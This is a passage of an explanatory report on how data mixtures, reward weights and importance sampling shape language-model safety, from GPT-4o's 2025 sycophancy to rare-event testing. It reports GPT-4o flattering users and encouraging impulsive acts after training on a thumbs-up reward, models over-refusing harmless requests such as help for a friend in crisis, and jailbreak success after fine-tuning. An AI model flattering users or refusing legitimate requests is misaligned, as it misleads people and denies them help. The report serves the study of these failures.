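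Recognising a crisis also doesn't guarantee a useful response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to sources of help. Transluce found that newer models connected people with human support more often than older ones. Both findings can be true if the older models did this very rarely.

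OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most mental-health tests of models had concentrated on emergencies, so developers knew less about how models handle everyday stress or a difficult relationship. The new test, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental-health experts, covers both.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it went back to the previous version.

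OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, including rewards for being correct, being safe and being liked by users. The update it describes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

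A new reward can do this even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the total is

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

and a user wants to send their boss a furious message. Advice to wait until tomorrow scores 2 on the main reward and 0 on the thumbs reward. Praise for the user's courage scores 1 on both. With $w = 0.5$, the advice wins by 2 to 1.5. With $w = 2$, the praise wins by 3 to 2.

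The problem therefore came partly from a weight on one kind of reward, and weighting situations by their consequences would not have fixed it. If the furious message could get the user fired and training counted this prompt 100 times, the totals would be 300 for the praise and 200 for the advice, so training would still favor the praise.

The reward itself was also flawed. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. They also rate a response long before they know how following it will turn out. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

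### Why did the tests miss it?

Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT, and the new model did well. But because training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, getting more of them provided little independent evidence that it was better.

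An average rating would also have hidden serious failures that users did complain about. Suppose people approve of 80% of responses, and an update raises approval to 81% for ordinary messages but cuts it to zero for the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. Overall approval still rises to 80.96%. A small trial also includes too few such conversations to rule out rare failures, by the rule of three. In practice, approval might not have fallen even in those conversations, since people in distress don't always prefer the safer answer.

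OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, although they included questions about suicide and health. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good ratings and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy to its tests, and committed to holding back models with behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

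Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes the April model's sycophancy to heavier weights on user satisfaction. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself. It doesn't give the weight of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or the results of training without that reward. Retraining the model with several values of the weight $w$, including zero, while holding the data and memory changes fixed would show how much of the sycophancy came from the reward.

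## How does the share of safety data change a model's behaviour?

OpenAI's updates changed several parts of training at once, but researchers working with smaller models have changed the balance of the data while changing little else. This is the simplest way to change the weights, since an unweighted objective weights each kind of example by its share of the data. Safety data usually consists of harmful requests paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. Developers want to know how much of it is enough and what happens if they use too much.

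### The first experiments

Meta varied the amount of safety data in 2023 while developing Llama 2. It trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behaviour, plus anything from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most a tenth of the mixture. As that share increased, the average safety score from Meta's own reward model rose and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score didn't change, probably because Meta already had so much helpfulness data.

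Adding safety data also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of 210 harmless requests that Meta had picked because they sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe called Christmas Crack.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions (0.5% to 9% of the total) and fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A few hundred safety examples, or about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with little effect on standard tests of ability. With too many, the models started to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones.

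In both experiments, each increase in safety data gave safety more weight and also added new harmful requests for the model to learn from. The results therefore can't separate the effect of weight from the effect of better coverage.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned models that already refused most harmful requests. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The same training raised the share for Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. The average loss on everyday instructions has no term that rewards a model for keeping its refusals, so a model can become less safe even when nobody is trying to make it so.

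Adding safety examples only partly restored the model's safety. When 250, 500 and 1,000 of them were mixed into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% of harmful requests, so quadrupling the number made no clear difference. The number mattered more when the other training data was harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model answered 91.8% of harmful requests. Adding 10 safety examples reduced this to 72.1%, 50 reduced it to 26.4%, and 100 reduced it to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Qi and colleagues expected only a partial recovery, because RLHF had made the original model safe and a few examples of refusals may not have the same effect.

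Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other topics. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these topics less well, although the pretraining data could also explain the difference.

### Changing the share but not the safety data

Later experiments came closer to isolating the effect of weight. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 4,000 safety examples mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. More general data protected the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. Because the safety examples never changed, poorer coverage of harmful requests can't explain the smaller gain.

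They then compared mixtures with training on safety data alone. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a jailbreak is a harmful request disguised to get past a model's refusals:

| Training | Safety share | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge test | Maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All parameters | 100% | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All parameters | 25% | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
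| LoRA | 100% | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

With safety data alone, the model stopped nearly every jailbreak but became almost useless. It scored 9.3% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%, which suggests that it often failed to choose an option at all. Mou and colleagues found that such models frequently refused harmless instructions. Adding general data prevented most of this damage but also most of the improvement on these jailbreaks. On two other sets of jailbreaks, the 25% mixture still cut the number that succeeded by 71% and 87%.

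The last row shows a model trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of added ones. The model kept nearly all the safety and ability, even though it was trained only on safety examples. Mou and colleagues explain that LoRA's changes were almost perpendicular to what the model's layers already did, so they interfered with it less. The advantage was smaller for Mistral-7B, which lost about 6% of its score on the knowledge test. Training only on safety data can therefore ruin a model or leave it almost as capable as before, depending on which parameters the developer trains.

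Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, measured over-refusal more directly in a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. In an early round, they greatly increased the refusals in the training data, to 1,539, but kept general examples at 200. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50% of harmless test requests. With 1,700 general examples, over-refusal dropped to 23.5%.

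That was trial and error, so they followed it with a controlled experiment. They kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, and varied only the amount of general data:

| General data in the mixture | Refusals in the mixture | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
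| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Raising the share of general data from 10% to 50% removed most of the over-refusal and reduced safety slightly, if at all. The increase at 60% could easily be noise, since it amounts to two more requests and each row comes from a single training run. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% but say they need larger tests to be sure.

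After they restored the general data in the earlier rounds, the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. They then tried a more targeted change, raising the number of helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating the ones about crises. Over-refusal fell from 8 to 4 of the 34 requests, while general data stayed at about 48% of the mixture. In a larger test, the resulting model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

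The training method mattered too. Menezes and colleagues had trained an earlier version of the model using DPO, on pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. The model learned to prefer the refusal in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO had made the complete refusal more likely relative to the complete harmful answer, but a refusal was still not the most likely way for the model to start a response, so more data of the same kind might not have helped.

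### Can a small dose protect a model during later training?

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data want to keep it safe without adding much data of their own. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation by giving Llama-2-7B some safety training and then fine-tuning it on one of three harmless tasks. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, was 66.0% after 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after a programming task, and 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

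They then gave each method that reused safety data a budget of 5% of the task data, or 250 safety examples for maths. This figure came from their reading of Bianchi and colleagues, and not from a search for the best share. The method they preferred, dark experience replay, adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x) - z \rVert^2\right].$$

Here $z$ contains the scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens before the new training, and $f(x)$ contains the scores that the current model gives. The expectation is an average over the safety examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that average. This method reduced the attack success rate after maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%, while maths accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

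Alssum and colleagues also tried smaller safety budgets in a harder test, where 10% of the customer's data was harmful. The attack success rate was 76.7% without protection, and 2.3%, 2.4% and 3.5% with safety budgets of 5%, 3% and 1%. The size of the budget may have mattered so little because the safety term is an average with its own weight, so cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 reduces their variety but not their total weight. Simply mixing in 5% safety data, which makes its weight depend on its share, gave a rate of 5.8%.

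### When safety data makes a model less safe

A small dose of the wrong data can do harm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. They drew these from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with a selection method of their own. The average attack success rates were:

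| Safety data added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate for Llama-3-8B, and larger amounts raised it further. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. Alssum and colleagues took the harmful examples for their own experiment from the dangerous portion of BeaverTails, so the dataset certainly contains some bad ones. A larger share of such data gives more weight to the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

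Even small amounts of Aegis lowered the attack success rate, but in some cases adding more raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples covered too few kinds of harm and that the models overfitted to them.

Their selection method looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. For each harmful request $x_i$ in the dataset, it compares the safe response $y_i$ with the response $\hat{y}_i$ that the model gives before fine-tuning:

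$$S_i = R(x_i, y_i) - R(x_i, \hat{y}_i).$$

The score $R$ measures how much more closely the model's internal representation of a request and response resembles those of known refusals than those of known harmful answers. If the model already refuses, the two terms in $S_i$ are similar, so $S_i$ is small. The method keeps the examples with the largest $S_i$.

Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful requests by whether the model already refused them, and used the same one-sentence refusal as the correct response to each. Training on requests that the model had answered harmfully protected all three models better than training on those it had refused. Because the responses were identical, the difference came from the choice of requests.

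Part of the method's advantage on BeaverTails comes from filtering, because it selects only from harmful requests paired with refusals. When a rival method applied the same filter and balanced the topics, but didn't score the gap, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 27.9%. That achieves about two thirds of the selected set's improvement over random selection, so removing bad examples probably helped more than finding the best ones.

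All of these attack success rates give minor and serious requests equal weight. For example, one test set that Bianchi and colleagues used includes questions about hacking Amazon to get free books and about the best poison for putting someone to sleep. The controlled experiments used models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so the shares of safety data that worked best may not suit a frontier model with far more capacity and safety training.

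### Why are some refusals easy to lose?

The wording of the safe responses also matters. Many models refuse in nearly the same words whatever the request. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a model learns such a stock phrase quickly but loses it easily, because the phrase has little to do with the request.

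To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a stock refusal or a fixed sentence about something unrelated. It learned both almost perfectly in about 100 training steps, including for requests it hadn't seen. The model could have learned the refusal in much the same way as the unrelated sentence, without learning anything about why a request was harmful.

They also measured the gradient that each kind of response would produce in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, using the same four harmful requests each time. The norm is the gradient's overall size:

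| Correct response in training | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
| Natural response to the particular request | 1.23 | 7.34 |

A loss of 6.74 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 0.1%, while a loss of 1.23 means about 29%. Natural responses were already close to what the model might write, so learning them required a much smaller change. The stock refusal's gradient was eight times as large as theirs, even though each example would count once in the average.

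Zhang and colleagues created natural responses for training by asking a chat model to analyse why each request was harmful and then respond appropriately. If a chat model usually gave stock refusals, they first weakened that tendency. They trained several models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, so safety data was always 10% of the mixture, and then continued training on harmless data.

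In one of these continuations, Llama-3-8B was trained on 7,473 maths problems. The version with stock refusals refused 60.6% of harmful requests before this training and 16.2% after it. With natural responses, the rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. The natural version kept about half of its refusals and the stock version about a quarter, although both started with the same share of safety data.

After training on 10,000 everyday instructions instead of maths, the rate of harmful answers rose from 41.9% to 79.8% with stock refusals and from 35.1% to 60.6% with natural responses. Natural responses led to fewer harmful answers in both cases, but neither version was safe enough to release.

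Some of the advantage could come from length. The natural responses averaged 117 words, while a stock refusal is usually a single sentence. When the loss is averaged per token, the extra length alone would give safety more weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient measurements don't separate length from the other differences. Comparing natural and stock responses of the same length in the full training experiment would help settle this. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that Claude learned more from responses that included ethical reasoning than from correct behaviour alone.

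Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer another explanation of why harmless fine-tuning can erode safety. A safety-trained model refuses some harmless requests because they sound dangerous. If later training data contains helpful answers to such requests, the model learns to answer them, and this can carry over to harmful requests. Filtering the data only for harmful content would not remove these examples.

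Training on ordinary data did little damage in the experiments. After training on everyday instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.13 on one set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). This supports the account, because a model would have refused very few of the everyday instructions anyway.

But it can't easily explain the losses after maths training, since models don't normally refuse to do arithmetic. Simple forgetting fits those results better. The models in *Unforgotten Safety* and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* were pretrained models given only a short course of safety training, whereas Wang and colleagues used finished chat models from Meta and Alibaba. The settings of the later training also matter. In the *DataRx* experiments, a learning rate ten times as high, which makes each update larger, generally improved performance on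 the task but eroded safety much more.

If Wang and colleagues are right, over-refusal could also make safety less durable, because a model that refuses many harmless requests gives later training more refusals to overturn. Too large a share of safety data would then both cause over-refusal and make the model's safety easier to lose when somebody next fine-tunes it. This prediction still needs a direct test.

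### Over-refusal as the price of too much weight

Whether a larger share of refusals does more good than harm depends on how common each kind of request is and how much each mistake matters. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 200 are harmless but sound harmful. At the rates that Menezes and colleagues measured with 50% general data, it would answer about 1.25 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 12 of the harmless ones. With 10% general data, it would answer none of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 65 harmless ones. The larger share of refusals is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 42 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

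Answering a request for instructions on making a weapon is clearly worse than wrongly refusing a harmless one. But wrongful refusals can also be serious. The person who asked the Portuguese model how to help a friend in crisis had an urgent, legitimate question, and a large weight on refusals made the model more likely to turn such people away. A developer who weights every sensitive topic towards refusal could therefore do worse on some of the cases that the weights were supposed to improve.

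A better option is to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Suppose the correct response to every training request containing the word "kill" is a refusal. Refusing whenever the word appears then fits the data perfectly, so gradient starvation can keep the model from learning the difference between killing weeds and killing people. If the data also included a few helpful answers about killing weeds, that rule would no longer fit, and the model would have to learn something closer to the real distinction.

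Natural responses don't remove the need for such examples. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the model with natural responses wrongly refused 9.6% of 250 harmless but sensitive requests, about the same as the 9.2% for stock refusals.

The balance between harmful and harmless requests may also need to last through later training. Half of the 10,000 examples that Alssum and colleagues first used to make their model safe were harmless requests that looked harmful. But they describe the examples reused by dark experience replay as unsafe requests with refusals. After maths training with some harmful data, the model with replay wrongly refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model, which answered almost anything.

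Another method in the same study reused no safety examples and instead kept the model's internal representations of the customer's data close to those of the safe model. The resulting model wrongly refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests and had an attack success rate of 2.7%. But when the harmful share of the customer's data rose from 10% to 20%, the attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay. Alssum and colleagues recommend replay because it protected better against harmful data, although it caused more over-refusal.

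*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a larger model, with 31.6 billion parameters. NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts, including common jailbreaks, and balanced them with safe ones. It weighted each dataset in the mixture by its estimate of how much data the model needed to do well on that dataset's task alone, not by the dataset's size. The model could therefore go through a small dataset many times and a large one only a few times.

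NVIDIA also varied how the model refused. For prompts about self-harm, it used templates that encouraged the model to direct people to suicide prevention helplines. Most attack benchmarks would count a bare refusal as safe, even though it would leave a suicidal person without help.

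## How do consequence weights and importance sampling work?

A developer who wants safety to count for more can collect new safety examples, repeat existing ones or multiply their loss. All three raise the weight of safety in the average loss, but they differ in how much noise they add to training and how much new information they give the model.

### One identity and three operations

Suppose $p(x)$ is the probability that request $x$ comes up in use, $c(x)$ is the cost of an error on it, and $L(x)$ is the model's loss. Consequence-weighted risk is the average of $c(x)L(x)$ over requests from $p$. If the training requests come from another distribution $q$, perhaps one with many more crises, multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ gives

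$$\mathbb{E}_p[c(x)L(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)L(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)L(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)L(x)\right].$$

The identity holds as long as $q$ can produce every request that contributes to the first sum. The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is an importance weight that corrects for drawing requests from $q$ instead of $p$. If crises make up 0.1% of requests in use and 50% of the draws, each crisis has a weight of 0.002.

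Developers can use the parts of this identity in three ways. The table applies them to the earlier example of 10,000 requests, in which 10 crises have a cost of 5,000 each and the other requests have a cost of 1:

| Operation | Crises among the draws | Weight of a crisis | Weight of a routine request | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the loss by the cost | 0.1% | 5,000 | 1 | Consequence-weighted risk |
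| Draw costly cases more often | 83% | 1 | 1 | Consequence-weighted risk, divided by 6 |
| Draw costly cases more often and correct back | 83% | 0.0012 | 6 | The original unweighted average |

A developer can emphasize high-stakes cases by multiplying their loss by a weight or by sampling them more often in proportion to that weight. Both methods have the same best model, because their objectives differ only by a constant factor. But if the developer samples high-stakes cases more often and then reweights the losses to recover the original average, those cases get no extra emphasis.

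Importance sampling is useful for reducing noise, but only if the extra draws go to the cases that contribute most of the average. If losses were similar on all requests in the example, it would increase the noise, because 17% of the draws would have to represent 99.9% of the requests. It works very well for measuring a rare failure, where almost every case contributes zero to the average.

A developer can also keep the consequence weight $c(x)$ and weight each example by $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}c(x)$. The objective is then consequence-weighted risk for any $q$, so the developer can choose $q$ purely to reduce noise.

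### Weight the loss or draw more often?

Training computes each update from a small batch of examples. Suppose each batch contains 100 requests, and let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the average gradients of a routine request and a crisis. With consequence weights, the expected update is $0.999\,g_r + 5\,g_c$. But about 90% of batches contain no crisis, so their coefficient on $g_c$ is 0. In a batch with one crisis, the coefficient is 50, ten times its expected value. The coefficient's standard deviation across batches is about 16.

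If 83% of the draws are crises instead, each batch of 100 contains about 83 of them. After scaling to keep the expected update the same, the standard deviation of the coefficient is about 0.22, which is 70 times smaller.

Large weights can also conflict with gradient clipping, which many training programs use to keep training stable by capping the size of each update. The cap would shrink the updates from the rare batches that contain a crisis and leave the others unchanged, so the crises would have much less influence than the developer intended.

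Drawing crisis examples more often also has a drawback if the developer has only ten of them. Each one would appear about eight times in every batch, and the model could memorise them.

### How much data is left after weighting?

Statisticians measure the price of unequal weights with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ examples, provided the individual losses vary by similar amounts. For 10 examples of weight 5,000 and 9,990 of weight 1, it is

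$$\frac{(50{,}000 + 9{,}990)^2}{10 \times 5{,}000^2 + 9{,}990} \approx 14.$$

So 10,000 examples estimate consequence-weighted risk about as precisely as 14 equally weighted ones would. Smaller weights cost less:

| Weight of each crisis | Crises' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 25 | 2.4% | about 6,460 |
| 100 | 9.1% | about 1,100 |
| 999 | 50% | about 40 |
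| 5,000 | 83% | about 14 |

Collecting new crises helps, but repeating the same ten doesn't, because the estimate still depends on those ten conversations. With 1,000 different crises, the developer could give each a weight of 50, which keeps their total weight at 50,000 and raises the effective sample size to about 1,430. The weight of 50 follows from the identity, because crises are now 100 times as common in the data as in use, so the correction divides their consequence weight by 100.

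If new examples are unavailable, a developer can shrink the largest weights. Kimura and Hino describe two ways of doing this for weights that correct a mismatch between training and use. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other puts a mixture of the two distributions in the denominator,

$$\frac{p(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,q(x) + \lambda\,p(x)},$$

so that no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. Both make training more stable but bias the estimate. Applied to costs, taking the square root would reduce a weight of 5,000 to 71. The effective sample size would rise to about 1,900, but the crises' share of the total weight would fall from 83% to 7%.

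### Which cases are worth drawing?

Each draw from $q$ contributes $p(x)c(x)L(x)/q(x)$ to the estimate of consequence-weighted risk $R_c$. Suppose $q$ is proportional to the numerator:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)\,L(x)}{R_c}.$$

Every draw then contributes exactly $R_c$, so a single draw gives the right answer. This is the best possible sampling distribution. It samples each case in proportion to the product of how common it is, how much is at stake and how badly the system handles it.

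Nobody can use $q^*$ directly, because computing it requires knowing the loss on every possible request and the value of $R_c$, the quantity the developer wants to estimate. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $q^*$ contains only the model's errors, so drawing from it requires already knowing all of them. During training, the losses also change with every update.

Developers therefore have to guess where the failures are, and a bad guess can be worse than none. If $q$ produces a dangerous request a thousand times less often than it really occurs, most samples will miss it and the estimate will look reassuringly low. If the request does turn up, its weight of 1,000 will dominate the estimate.

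### Weighting by difficulty

Because $q^*$ contains the loss, drawing difficult cases more often can make sense even for someone who cares only about costs. With the correction $p(x)/q(x)$, it changes only the noise. Focal loss, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, has no such correction and therefore changes the objective. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

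$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-\hat{p})^{\gamma}\log \hat{p},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer and $\gamma$ is often 2.

Focal loss multiplies an example's loss by an extra factor, which is 0.0001 when the model assigns the target response a probability of 0.99 and 0.81 when the probability is 0.1. If those are a model's probabilities for an obvious overdose and a Latin limerick, respectively, focal loss gives the limerick 8,100 times the weight of the overdose. It also gives a large weight to examples with wrong labels, since a good model assigns those labels a low probability.

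A consequence weight depends on the harm of an error and stays the same as the model improves. An overdose question with a weight of 5,000 keeps that weight when the model's confidence reaches 0.99, so training continues to push for greater reliability. Focal loss could help with a crisis that is hard to recognise, but only because it weights examples by difficulty rather than harm.

### Rare events in a simulator

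Importance sampling is easiest in a simulator, where researchers can make a rare event as common as they like. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), Frank, Mannor and Precup simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The network had no spare routes, so any failure cut off some of the traffic and led to a heavy penalty.

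They wanted to estimate the long-run value of a fixed plan for running the network. Their algorithm kept track of how much of the value came from failures, $T$, and how much from normal operation, $U$, and simulated failures with probability

$$\frac{|T|}{|T| + |U|}.$$

This approximates $q^*$ more closely as the estimates improve. The algorithm settled on a failure rate of about once every 54 days for each link, 27 times the real rate, and reduced the weight of each failure to compensate. Its estimate converged quickly. The standard method, temporal difference learning, was much noisier but reached the same value on longer runs, as it should when the correction leaves the objective unchanged.

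The algorithm requires the true failure rate, which a network operator may know but a chatbot developer usually doesn't. Temporal difference learning, which updates the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, can also be more efficient than this comparison suggests. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that a version of it needs far less data than averaging the outcomes of complete runs.

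### Testing self-driving cars

Researchers have taken rare-event simulation furthest in driving, where crashes are so rare that it can take hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analysed why this also makes training difficult. Suppose only a share $\rho$ of the data is safety-critical and the gradients from all other data cancel out on average. Dropping the other data then leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If gradients are also about equally large in both kinds of data, the variances satisfy

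$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \geq \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}}{\rho}.$$

If one case in a million is critical, training on everything makes the variance at least a million times higher. Liu and Feng add that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, because a model needs to learn how crashes are avoided. Similarly, a chatbot would need examples of crises that went well. But their first assumption doesn't fit a general chatbot, which learns most of what it does from routine requests.

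Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the idea in a 2023 study in *Nature*. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how they removed the long uneventful stretches from traffic data and used the dangerous moments to train virtual drivers. A real car on a test track then encountered these drivers in mixed reality. The method cut test miles by 99.99%.

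In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain a newer version. At each moment, the simulator takes each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make and multiplies its probability in ordinary traffic by the chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test. The product is $p(x)L(x)$, with a crash as the loss. The true chance of a crash depends on the car and is unknown, so they estimate it with a model of a human driver. The simulator makes the most threatening vehicle behave dangerously more often and does not change how the others behave.

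The importance weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios at every step. If a vehicle cuts in 1,000 times as often as it would in reality, a crash after one such manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash. These products can be extremely noisy. If the ratios are independent, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the product of 10 has a variance of about 1.6, and the product of 100 has a variance of almost 14,000. Altering one vehicle at a time keeps most of the ratios at exactly 1.

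*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. To check the simulator, the paper also simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads.

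The car crashed once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation could have measured the rate without much trouble. The method should be more useful for a car nearly as safe as a human driver. The test also found bugs that fixed scenarios would probably have missed, such as one that left the car stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position. The developers fixed that bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

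### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to very small language models with one, two or four layers. They gave the models random sequences of tokens, such as fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They also ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

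Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With plain sampling, an output with a probability of 1 in 10 million would have a 0.7% chance of appearing even once. The better method for the larger models drew inputs from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token and $\tau$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. It started from one input and repeatedly replaced a token, using the gradient to find promising replacements. The two importance-sampling methods did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

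However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

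Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into more common steps. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could be the last of eight stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. The method moves through the model's internal activations instead of searching for text, so it rarely gives an estimate of zero. But it relies on a simplified description of how those activations vary, which sometimes made its estimates much too low.

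Both studies looked at single tokens, but a harmful answer is usually a long piece of text. Angell and colleagues' estimates, discussed earlier, covered complete answers. Their $q$ was a version of the model that they had steered towards unsafe behaviour, and they corrected for how much more likely this version was than the original to produce each answer.

### Searching for failures and training on them

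A developer who has found inputs that cause a failure can also train on them, which is called adversarial training. Wu and Hilton show that this is closely related to importance sampling, because using gradient descent to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding failures and training on them. Adversarial training usually leaves out the correction $p(x)/q(x)$, so it gives these failures more weight than their frequency alone would. How much more depends partly on how easy they were to find.

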